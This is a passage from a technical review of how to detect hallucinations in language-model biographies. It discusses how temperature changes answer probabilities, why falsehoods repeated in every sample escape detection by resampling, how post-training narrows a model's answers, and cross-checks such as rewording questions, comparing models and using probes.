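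Nobody knows K in advance. The full method estimates from 200 training questions how many meanings a question tends to have, then averages over the values of K that are consistent with the answers so far.

The method also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer. If the model gave the single answer "Uppsala" a probability of 0.95, the Uppsala meaning has a probability of at least 0.95. If there are only two possible meanings, the entropy is then at most 0.20. The method can therefore produce a useful score from one answer if the service provides token probabilities.

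After each answer, the program calculates the variance of its entropy estimate and stops sampling when the variance falls below a chosen limit. A question with a predictable answer may need only one or two samples, which leaves more for questions whose answers vary. On average, this approach needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC.

The Bayesian method improves most on the standard count when there are few samples. With a fixed number of answers per question, its AUROC was higher by an average of 0.07 with two answers and 0.02 with five. All the tests used short questions. The stopping rule should suit detectors that sample answers about each claim separately, because they can collect more answers for the doubtful claims. It suits direct entailment less well, because each extra sample is a whole new biography, even if only one claim needs more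 evidence.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

Before choosing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, give the standard formula that turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(l_i / T) / Σ exp(l_m / T), summed over all tokens m

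Here l_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

With only two options, the formula raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. If Uppsala has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, the odds of Uppsala over Lund are 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 9², or 81 to 1, and at temperature 2 they become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1.

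| Temperature | Probability of Uppsala | Chance that all ten samples name it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

Ten samples at temperature 0.5 have only a 12% chance of containing a different answer, compared with 10% for a single sample at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore remove most of the benefit of drawing more samples.

Raising the temperature is less effective against a falsehood to which the model assigns a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.9999 at temperature 1, it is still 0.99 at temperature 2, and ten samples will all repeat the falsehood 90% of the time.

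A real vocabulary also contains far more than two tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point in the text. Suppose Uppsala has a probability of 0.9, Lund has 0.09, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01. The unsuitable tokens would have a combined probability of about 9% at temperature 1.2 and 89% at temperature 2, where the text would become incoherent. Many systems avoid this by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. Moslonka and colleagues, for example, kept only the 50 most likely. Doing so here would reduce the unsuitable tokens' combined probability at temperature 2 to about 4%.

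### Why true answers start to vary too

A higher temperature affects true claims in the same way. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model states Lindholm's nationality correctly with probability 0.99 and names Uppsala with probability 0.9, and that each claim has one alternative. The last column gives the chance that a detector with ten samples rates Uppsala as more suspect than her nationality, counting ties as half.

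| Temperature | Nationality (true) | Uppsala (false) | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.988 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

At temperature 0.5, both claims usually appear in all ten samples, so the detector can't separate them. At temperature 4, both vary so much that the detector can't separate them either. The best temperature is somewhere in between, but exactly where depends on the probabilities, which the user doesn't know.

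The effect of temperature also depends on how many alternatives each claim has. Suppose the model gives the correct employer a probability of 0.6 and one other employer 0.4. It also gives the correct year of death 0.6, but splits the remaining 0.4 equally among ten other years. At temperature 1, the correct employer and the correct year appear equally often. At temperature 2, the probability of the correct employer falls to 0.55, while that of the correct year falls to 0.28. Raising the temperature can therefore make dates look less reliable than facts with few plausible alternatives, even when both had the same probability at temperature 1.

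### Temperature experiments

Pawar and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 on short questions and found that no single temperature was best in every case. The contrast was clearest in the AUROC scores, on two datasets, of a trained classifier that combines disagreement in meaning with token probabilities.

| Dataset | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.700 | 0.461 |
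| HotpotQA | 0.634 | 0.706 |

AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions, many of which have several correct answers. One asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and its accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A higher temperature may produce more of these correct answers, and a detector can wrongly count the differences between them as signs of an error.

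On HotpotQA, the share of questions for which all the answers had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the classifier more disagreement to use. This explanation fits AmbigQA less well, because the classifier did best there at the temperature where agreement was most common.

Each dataset had about 200 questions, and the confidence intervals for the classifier's scores at the default temperature were roughly ±0.1. The fall on AmbigQA is probably too large to be noise, but the rise on HotpotQA could be noise. The classifier also uses token probabilities, so these results don't show how semantic entropy alone would respond.

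There is less evidence on biographies. Bouchard and colleagues used one fixed temperature. Even on short questions, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* kept Farquhar and colleagues' sampling temperature of 1 without tuning it, because generating answers was expensive. Temperature 1 is a reasonable default because the samples then follow the model's own probabilities, but none of these studies established that it is best for detecting errors in biographies.

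Changing the temperature also changes what a given score means. In the example with Lindholm's nationality and doctorate, the expected suspicion scores at temperature 1 are 0.01 for the true claim and 0.10 for the false one, so a threshold of 0.05 would separate them. At temperature 2, the scores become 0.09 and 0.25, and the same threshold would flag both. A user who changes the temperature therefore has to choose a new threshold.

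According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface and the open-source program vLLM typically report token probabilities as if the temperature were 1, whatever setting produced the text. At temperature 0.5, Uppsala will make up about 99% of the samples, but its reported probability will still be 0.9. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers will reflect the 99%, and the version that uses token probabilities will partly reflect the 0.9, so the two can differ even when they group the answers identically.

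### If the user can't set the temperature

If a service fixes the temperature, the user can still draw more samples. At a fixed temperature of 1, the calculations for p^N still apply, but the main response is also a random draw, because the user can't lower the temperature to get the model's most likely answer. Suppose the model gives one birthplace a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest among other towns. The main response would almost always give the most likely town at a temperature near 0, but would give a different one 30% of the time at temperature 1. A user could reduce this problem by generating all the biographies first and choosing the one whose claims have the most support from the others.

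Models that reason before answering complicate the calculation further, because they make random choices throughout the reasoning. Suppose nine in ten lines of reasoning lead to Uppsala and one leads to Lund. By the time the model writes the final answer, it may assign a probability close to 1 to whichever university it reached, even though a new attempt would still have a 10% chance of reaching Lund. Resampling can detect this uncertainty only if the model redoes the reasoning for each sample, not just the final answer.

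Bouchard and colleagues' results suggest that direct comparison still works with reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason by default. Pro's claims varied the least across samples of the five models tested, but direct entailment still separated true claims from false ones better on its biographies than on GPT-4o's. The researchers did not vary the amount of reasoning, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning would make the samples agree more often on the same mistakes.

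## Why repeated falsehoods escape detection

In the running example, all ten samples repeat both Marta Lindholm's true nationality and her false doctorate from Uppsala. SelfCheckGPT's prompted scorer gives both claims a suspicion score of 0, direct entailment gives both a support score close to 1, and semantic entropy would be 0 for both, so no threshold on these scores can separate the true claim from the false one.

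Tan and colleagues call such falsehoods "self-consistent errors", but other papers use different terms. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that recur "stubborn" and errors that change from sample to sample "transient". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however the question is worded, which is almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.

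### How a detector can do worse than guessing

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank true claims as more suspect than false ones. Suppose every false claim in a test set appears in all the samples, so each one gets a suspicion score of 0. Of the true claims, 70% also appear in all the samples and 30% vary, like Lindholm's birthplace. A false claim ties with the stable true claims, which counts as half a correct ranking, and scores lower than the varying ones, which counts as zero. The AUROC is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Even if every true claim were stable, the AUROC would only reach 0.5.

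Most test sets contain both repeated and varying falsehoods, and AUROC averages over all of them. Let r be the share of false claims that every sample repeats, s the share of true claims that every sample repeats, and A the detector's AUROC on the other false claims. Then

AUROC = r × s/2 + (1 − r) × A

With s = 0.7 and A = 0.9, the result depends heavily on r.

| Share of false claims that every sample repeats | AUROC |
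|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 |

The detector finds varying errors equally well in every row. A low score on a new model may therefore mean that most of the model's remaining errors are repeated.

### Detectors tested on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately. They asked four open models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. When the first answer was wrong, they classed it as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

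They then built two test sets for each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, one for each kind of error. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the eight combinations.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
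| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy did poorly partly because of how Tan and colleagues defined repeated errors. They selected errors on which 15 samples agreed, then tested a detector that looks for disagreement among ten samples at the same temperature, so there was probably little disagreement to find.

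The low temperature also makes the category of "self-consistent" errors broader than its name suggests. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, like Uppsala in the earlier example, would appear in all 15 samples 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, compared with 21% at temperature 1. Some of these errors would probably have varied between samples at the higher temperature that most of the detectors described earlier use.

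The other rows are more informative, because agreement between samples doesn't directly determine their scores. Token probabilities, the model's own verdict and its internal states all distinguished correct answers from repeated errors less well than from varying errors. Repeated falsehoods therefore seem to resemble learned facts inside the model as well as in its output. The resemblance isn't complete, since the classifiers still did much better than chance.

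Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of the total, which, by the formula above, would lower a detector's AUROC even as the model became more accurate. The counts alone can't show whether the same errors persisted or some varying errors became repeated ones.

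### How often wrong answers all agree

Other studies give very different figures for the share of errors that escape detection because the model repeats them. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, ten times each. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The share would probably be higher if it included errors repeated in different words.

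Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by meaning and found much higher rates. Among the questions the model got wrong, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on the ambiguous questions of AmbigQA to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

Their clustering method probably inflates these rates. It groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, not by entailment. An answer joins a cluster if the similarity reaches a threshold of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the dataset. Two long answers can be very similar by this measure and still disagree about one detail. For one of the finance questions, the correct answer was 15 December 2022, and the model answered 15 December 2021. If some samples gave 2021 and others 2022, the method could put them all in one cluster. An entailment test should separate them, because neither date entails the other.

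Results for GPT-5.4 support this explanation. The table compares standard semantic entropy with von Neumann entropy, which Pawar and colleagues calculated from the same embeddings. Von Neumann entropy uses how similar each pair of answers is, without sorting the answers into clusters.

| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy (AUROC) | Von Neumann entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 |
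| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 |

On the financial summaries and the cheques, clustering discarded differences between answers that helped to separate wrong answers from right ones. Those differences may have been in wording or emphasis rather than in the disputed fact. The 99% figure for summaries is therefore better evidence about this form of semantic entropy than about how often GPT-5.4 or any other model repeats a falsehood.

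Von Neumann entropy also stayed close to chance on the finance and law questions and on SQuAD. Either the answers agreed, or the embeddings were too insensitive to capture the differences between them, as they might be when only a year changes. Some scores were slightly below 0.5, but with at most 200 questions per dataset, such small gaps don't show that the detector did worse than guessing.

### Errors despite knowing the answer

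Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. They used two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and began with three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered every question six times, once by taking the most likely tokens and five times at temperature 0.5. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer only if all six attempts were correct. This was the case for about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and just under a third of those from Natural Questions.

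They then changed the text that came before the question. Some versions described a timid user or a pair of students, but others simply told the model to be accurate. The models now got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt. For example, Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific after being told to be factual and precise.

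Simhi and colleagues then measured the model's certainty in these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors still fell on the certain side. These high-certainty errors also recurred across differently worded prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did, so they were probably not just noise.

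For the most natural prompts, the two sets of figures together imply that confident errors affected very roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions a model could otherwise answer. An answer given with high certainty may not appear in every sample, since two of the three certainty measures use only the first token. But an answer with a high enough probability usually will.

Lindholm's doctorate could be an error of this kind. The ten samples that name Uppsala all came from the same prompt, and the model might name Lund if the prompt were worded differently.

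### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues do not establish why errors repeat, but they suggest widespread misconceptions in the training text and biases from supervised training as possible causes. For false claims about people, it also seems plausible that the model confuses the person with a namesake or makes a default guess based on what it has learned about the person.

A model that learns from text containing the same mistake many times should learn the mistake. If several reference works had copied one another and wrongly placed Lindholm in Uppsala, the model should assign Uppsala a high probability. *Rethinking Hallucinations* partly supports this. Models scored between 25% and 30% on both TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. When the prompt changed, their errors tended to stay the same on TruthfulQA but vary on Med-HALT.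 This is consistent with models learning popular errors as if they were facts, but the experiment did not trace the errors to particular documents.

*HALoGEN* (2025) did search training text, and one of its tests is close to Lindholm's case. Models had given wrong educational histories for US senators, and for the Llama models, the correct history was often in C4, a large collection of web pages. The models could therefore be wrong even when their training data probably included the right information. However, C4 was only a stand-in for Llama's training data, which Meta has not disclosed, and that data may also have included incorrect pages. The test also didn't check whether the models repeated the same wrong college in every sample.

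Copied mistakes are probably not the main cause of the errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Companies train their models on much of the same public web text, so the two models should share more errors if most came from widely copied mistakes. Their difference in size may partly explain why they share so few.

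A model could repeat a falsehood because it confuses two people with the same name, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Suppose a second Marta Lindholm, a well-known chemist, took a doctorate at Uppsala. If the training text mentions the chemist far more often, every biography of the botanist might include the chemist's degree. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) deals with biographies that combine facts about different people with the same name. Each fact can be true of one of them even though the whole description fits nobody. The paper therefore extends FActScore by having a language model group the facts by person before checking them. Merging people is a well-documented error, but the idea that models merge them the same way in every sample is a conjecture.

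Another conjecture is that a model repeats a default guess when it doesn't know a fact. It may have learned that Lindholm was a Swedish botanist but not where she studied. If most Swedish botanists in its training text went to Uppsala, it might give Uppsala a probability of 0.97, and there would be a 74% chance that all ten samples name it. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* associates missing knowledge with errors that vary. That makes sense for a birthday, since no date is much likelier than another, but less sense for a nationality, profession or university, since a name or career may point strongly to one answer. If models do repeat default guesses, repeated falsehoods should be more common for those facts than for dates.

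### How later training narrows a model's answers

There is more direct evidence on the effect of post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. They may then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

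These methods could turn an error that varies between samples into one that repeats. Suppose the base model gives Uppsala a probability of 0.6 and Lund 0.4. All ten samples would then name Uppsala only 0.6% of the time. If post-training raised the probability of Uppsala to 0.98, they would all name it 82% of the time, even though the model had learned nothing new about Lindholm.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues explain why base models should be less prone to this. Suppose whenever 70% of a model's answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict text better by moving some probability away from that answer. The first stage of training rewards such improvements, so it should bring the two percentages together. A model whose level of agreement matches its accuracy is called calibrated.

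The tests covered trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with 50 answers per question drawn at temperature 1 from models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Many of the post-trained models were not, and these were typically overconfident, with answers that agreed with each other more often than they were right.

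If a calibrated base model gives the same answer in every sample, that answer should almost always be correct. This holds only on average over a set of questions, so the model could still repeat a few popular misconceptions. But it suggests that the assumption behind resampling is more reliable before post-training than after.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which training stage worsened calibration. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The version that had also gone through DPO was significantly worse.

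In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how often ten answers to a TruthfulQA question formed a single cluster. The table shows the results for three model families on 200 questions.

| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

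The increase for Qwen is large, from 2 questions to 57. Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO based on the Zephyr models, but their count rose only from 3 questions to 8 during DPO. Tulu 3 also went through DPO and had just one such question, so the effect depends on how developers carry out the training.

Liu's main clustering method also compares pairs of neighbouring characters, so it measures similarity of wording more than of meaning. Assistants often write in a more uniform style than base models, which could account for part of the increase. The results for longer answers are inconsistent. The paper's abstract reports a rate of 33.5% with a limit of 200 tokens, but in a separate test on 50 questions the rate fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 8% at 200. This inconsistency matters for biographies, which are usually longer than answers to trivia questions.

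Other evidence suggests that DPO is not always responsible for lost diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of one model, called Think and Instruct, through the same three stages of training. Averaged over 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Instruct lost 38% at that stage and had its sharpest fall during DPO. The paper suggests that Think lost diversity early because its example answers came from only two other models. Reinforcement learning later increased Think's diversity on most tasks.

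Diversity can also fall because a model repeats correct answers more often. Part of the fall was on mathematics problems, where this should happen as a model improves. Confidence in wrong answers is a more direct test, and Simhi and colleagues found that it was higher after post-training. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token. About 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or higher before post-training, and about 20% had a certainty of 0.9 or higher afterward.

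*Rethinking Hallucinations* describes a case in which Llama 3 8B and its post-trained version both chose the wrong treatment for a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. When the researchers reordered the options, the base model changed its choice, but the post-trained model always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A detector based on disagreement between answers could have caught only the base model's error.

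Post-training can therefore narrow a model's answers and make it more confident in wrong ones, though the size of the effect depends on the model and the training method. None of these experiments tracked false claims about people across training stages, so the effect on biographies is still an inference. Training may also be able to reverse the narrowing. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to encourage varied answers, so that more errors would show up as disagreement between samples.

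### Repeated falsehoods in biographies

Tan, Simhi, Pawar and their colleagues tested models on trivia, science, finance and similar material. They didn't measure how often a false claim in a biography recurs in every sample, so their rates may not carry over. For example, a model that would always name the same university when asked where someone studied might mention it in only six out of ten short biographies.

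Bouchard and colleagues' filtering experiment allows a rough estimate of how many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's false claims appear in every sample. Only about 5 of every 28 false claims were in the half of claims with the most support from other samples. A false claim that appeared in all ten samples should have been in that half, which suggests that at most about 18% of false claims were repeated every time. The real share was probably lower, because many claims in the top half would have appeared in only some samples.

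However, the estimate depends on the labels. If any true details were labelled false because Wikipedia omits them, they probably varied between samples, which would make repeated falsehoods look rarer than they are. Researchers should be able to measure repeated falsehoods directly, since *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* already scores claims in biographies by how often they recur. They would need to count the claims labelled false that have the highest possible score and check by hand that they are false.

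In published examples about real people, some falsehoods repeat across samples more than others. The three birthdays invented for Kalai were all different, but three of five biographies supported the false claim that Rory Byrne was an architect. A detector that flags a claim only when most samples fail to support it would miss the claim about Byrne.

The best-known case is harder to classify. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The answer also included correct details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children.

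The complaint concerns the answer Holmen received, which shows that ChatGPT produced a serious falsehood but not that it would have done so again. The crime could have been a confabulation, in which case a second sample would have described a different life, or it could have appeared every time. ChatGPT can now search the web for information about people, so testing the current version would not answer this. Someone would have had to ask the original version the same question several times and keep all the answers.

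## Second checks that can catch repeated falsehoods

If a model wrongly names Uppsala in every biography of Marta Lindholm, sending the same request again won't expose the error. A detector needs other evidence, which it can get by rewording the question, querying a different model, examining token probabilities or checking an outside text.

### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two types of error that resampling misses. In a question-level hallucination, the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to one wording of a question but can answer other wordings correctly. In a model-level hallucination, one model gets the answer wrong and another, sometimes a smaller one, gets it right.

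In one of their examples, a model repeatedly answered that the prime number 3691 was not prime and gave false divisors. When asked instead whether 3691 was divisible only by 1 and 3691, the same model answered yes.

The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that don't mean the same thing.
2. The original model answers each rewording once.
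3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It needs the questions as well as the answers, because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does 3691 have other divisors?"
4. The score, Q, is the share of new pairs that disagree with the original.

A second model can also answer the original question and the rewordings, which gives two more scores, M and QM. The full score is

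Total = Q + λ × (M + QM)

where λ sets how much weight the second model gets, normally 1. Suppose four of ten rewordings lead the first model to name Lund as the place of Lindholm's doctorate. Q is then 0.4, whereas resampling gave the false claim a score of 0. If the second model names Lund every time, M and QM are both 1, and the total is 2.4 out of a possible 3.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to two sets of 250 open questions, which they labelled by hand. The second model was Guanaco 33B, an open model. These are the AUROC scores.

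| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rewording | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewording and second model | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording helped by about 0.07 on both sets. The second model helped more on HotpotQA but gave no gain beyond rewording on Natural Questions, where GPT-3.5 was the stronger of the two models.

The paper's most striking result is less informative. Rewording questions about prime numbers raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994, but every number in the set was prime, and the researchers wrote the false answers from a template. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question would have scored perfectly, even if it could not recognise a prime.

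Another test, closer to biography, asked whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college. On a set containing only false answers, resampling caught 29.6% and rewording caught 97.0%. Adding Guanaco as a second model reduced this to 85.6%, because Guanaco often declined to answer. A second model therefore helps only if it has learned something about the subject.

Rewording also takes more computation. The benefit levelled off after about five rewordings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using two to four. With four rewordings per claim, a biography of 25 claims would need 100 new answers from the original model, plus the calls to write the rewordings and compare the answers. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors often recur across differently worded prompts, so rewording would still miss some errors.

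### Comparing several models' answers

Different models often repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues, for example, found a 9.6% overlap between two models. Disagreement between models is therefore a promising sign that a claim is false, but a second model may also disagree with a true claim because it lacks the relevant information.

Suppose a model repeats 100 claims in every sample, 90 true and 10 false. A second model disagrees with 9 of the false claims and 18 of the true ones. Checking the 27 disputed claims would uncover 9 of the 10 errors, but two thirds of the disputes would be false alarms.

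Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this signal into a score that needs only the text of the answers:

Own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

Total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models

Disagreement between models = total uncertainty − own variation

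Suppose the similarity is 1 if two answers name the same university and 0 otherwise. The first model always names Uppsala, so its own variation is 0. If one of four other models also names Uppsala and three name Lund, the average similarity is 0.25 and the total uncertainty is 0.75.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets. They compared ten answers from one model with ten from the group, two per model. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than own variation on every dataset, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. They also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

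Comparing answers between models helped most where resampling is weakest. Among the 5% of answers that varied least across samples from the same model, wrong answers had significantly more disagreement between models than correct ones. The difference shrank as the model's own answers became more varied. A detector with a limited budget should therefore use other models to check the claims that every sample repeats. Some earlier methods did the opposite, using another model only when the first model's answers seemed uncertain.

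Disagreement is less informative when a question has many correct answers. The method should work better for a question about Lindholm's year of death than for one about what she was known for. It would also work poorly for comparing whole biographies, because two accurate ones can cover different events.

### Reading a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues examine the second model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads text, instead of asking it for an answer. A small classifier called a probe learns from labelled examples to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong.

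They give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then train a probe on the resulting hidden states. They combine its score with that of a probe on the first model:

Score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They choose λ using a separate set of labelled answers. The table gives the range of AUROC scores on repeated errors, across four models and two datasets.

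| Probe's training data | First model only | Both models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.75–0.86 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.015–0.082 |
| The other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.050–0.100 |

These scores are far better than semantic entropy's 0.36 to 0.54 on the same errors. The gains were mostly larger when the probes were tested on a dataset they had not been trained on, which matters here because neither dataset contains biographies.

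Part of the improvement probably comes from using a more capable model. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best value of λ was 1, so the combined score ignored the first model. A user with access to such a model might do better to have it write the biography.

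The method requires labelled answers and a second model with accessible hidden states. The second probe needs only the text of the first model's answer, so it could in principle check a biography from a closed commercial model.

### When the models share a source

Two models can agree on a falsehood because they learned it from the same source. If several companies train on a web page that wrongly places Lindholm at Uppsala, five models that name Uppsala don't provide five independent pieces of evidence.

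Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate uncertainty when models share training data. The method's gains were limited on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could also have contributed.

The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found is encouraging, but they tested only one pair of models and no claims about people. Overlap could be higher for a person described on only a few web pages, since one false page would make up more of what each model learned about that person.

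### Adding token probabilities

Some services return the probability of each token. If ten samples all name Uppsala, a detector can use these probabilities to tell whether the model gave that name a probability of 0.95 or 0.9999, which the text of the samples can't show. This helps catch repeated falsehoods only if the model gives them at least slightly lower probabilities than it gives true claims.

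Pawar and colleagues tested several ways to combine token probabilities with disagreement in meaning:

- **TopK** adds the average uncertainty over the most likely tokens to the variation in confidence between samples. It needs no training.
- **CoCoA**, an existing method, multiplies the main answer's token uncertainty by how much the answer differs in meaning from the samples. This suits repeated falsehoods poorly, because a difference near zero makes the whole score near zero.
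- **Gated** uses semantic entropy when the samples form two or more clusters. When they form only one, it switches to a classifier trained on token probabilities.
- **Stacked** gives a trained classifier both kinds of information for every question.

The next table shows AUROC scores for GPT-5.4 on the five text datasets with more than 100 questions. The Gated and Stacked versions shown use the corrected entropy of McCabe and colleagues.

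| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy | TopK | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.611 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.409 | 0.516 |

Token probabilities helped most on SQuAD and on the finance and law questions. A wrong answer to a finance or law question may differ from the right one by a single date or amount, and many claims in biographies depend on such details. The combined methods added little or did worse on AmbigQA and the financial summaries.

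Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. These counts use whichever of its three versions did best each time, so they somewhat overstate its performance. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of repeated errors (wrong answers whose samples formed one cluster) still had lower TopK uncertainty than the median correct answer. An uninformative score would put about half of them below that median, so token probabilities did not help on the worst dataset.

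Gated and Stacked also need labelled answers from the subject they will be used on. Pawar and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on one subject works on another. It may not, because the strongest clue on SQuAD was the length of the answer, which may reflect that dataset's format more than any general sign of error. A user would therefore have to label a collection of biographical claims before checking biographies. TopK avoids this training but still needs representative examples to set a threshold.

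### How sampling ranks against other detectors

OpenHalDet, the 2026 comparison of 16 detectors, includes two sets of open factual questions, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues gave every detector the same model answers, and the sampling methods used five samples. The table shows their AUROC results averaged over five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
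|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT's entailment scorer | Samples | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Samples and their probabilities | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and labelled answers | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| PRISM | Hidden states and labelled answers | 0.87 | 0.76 |

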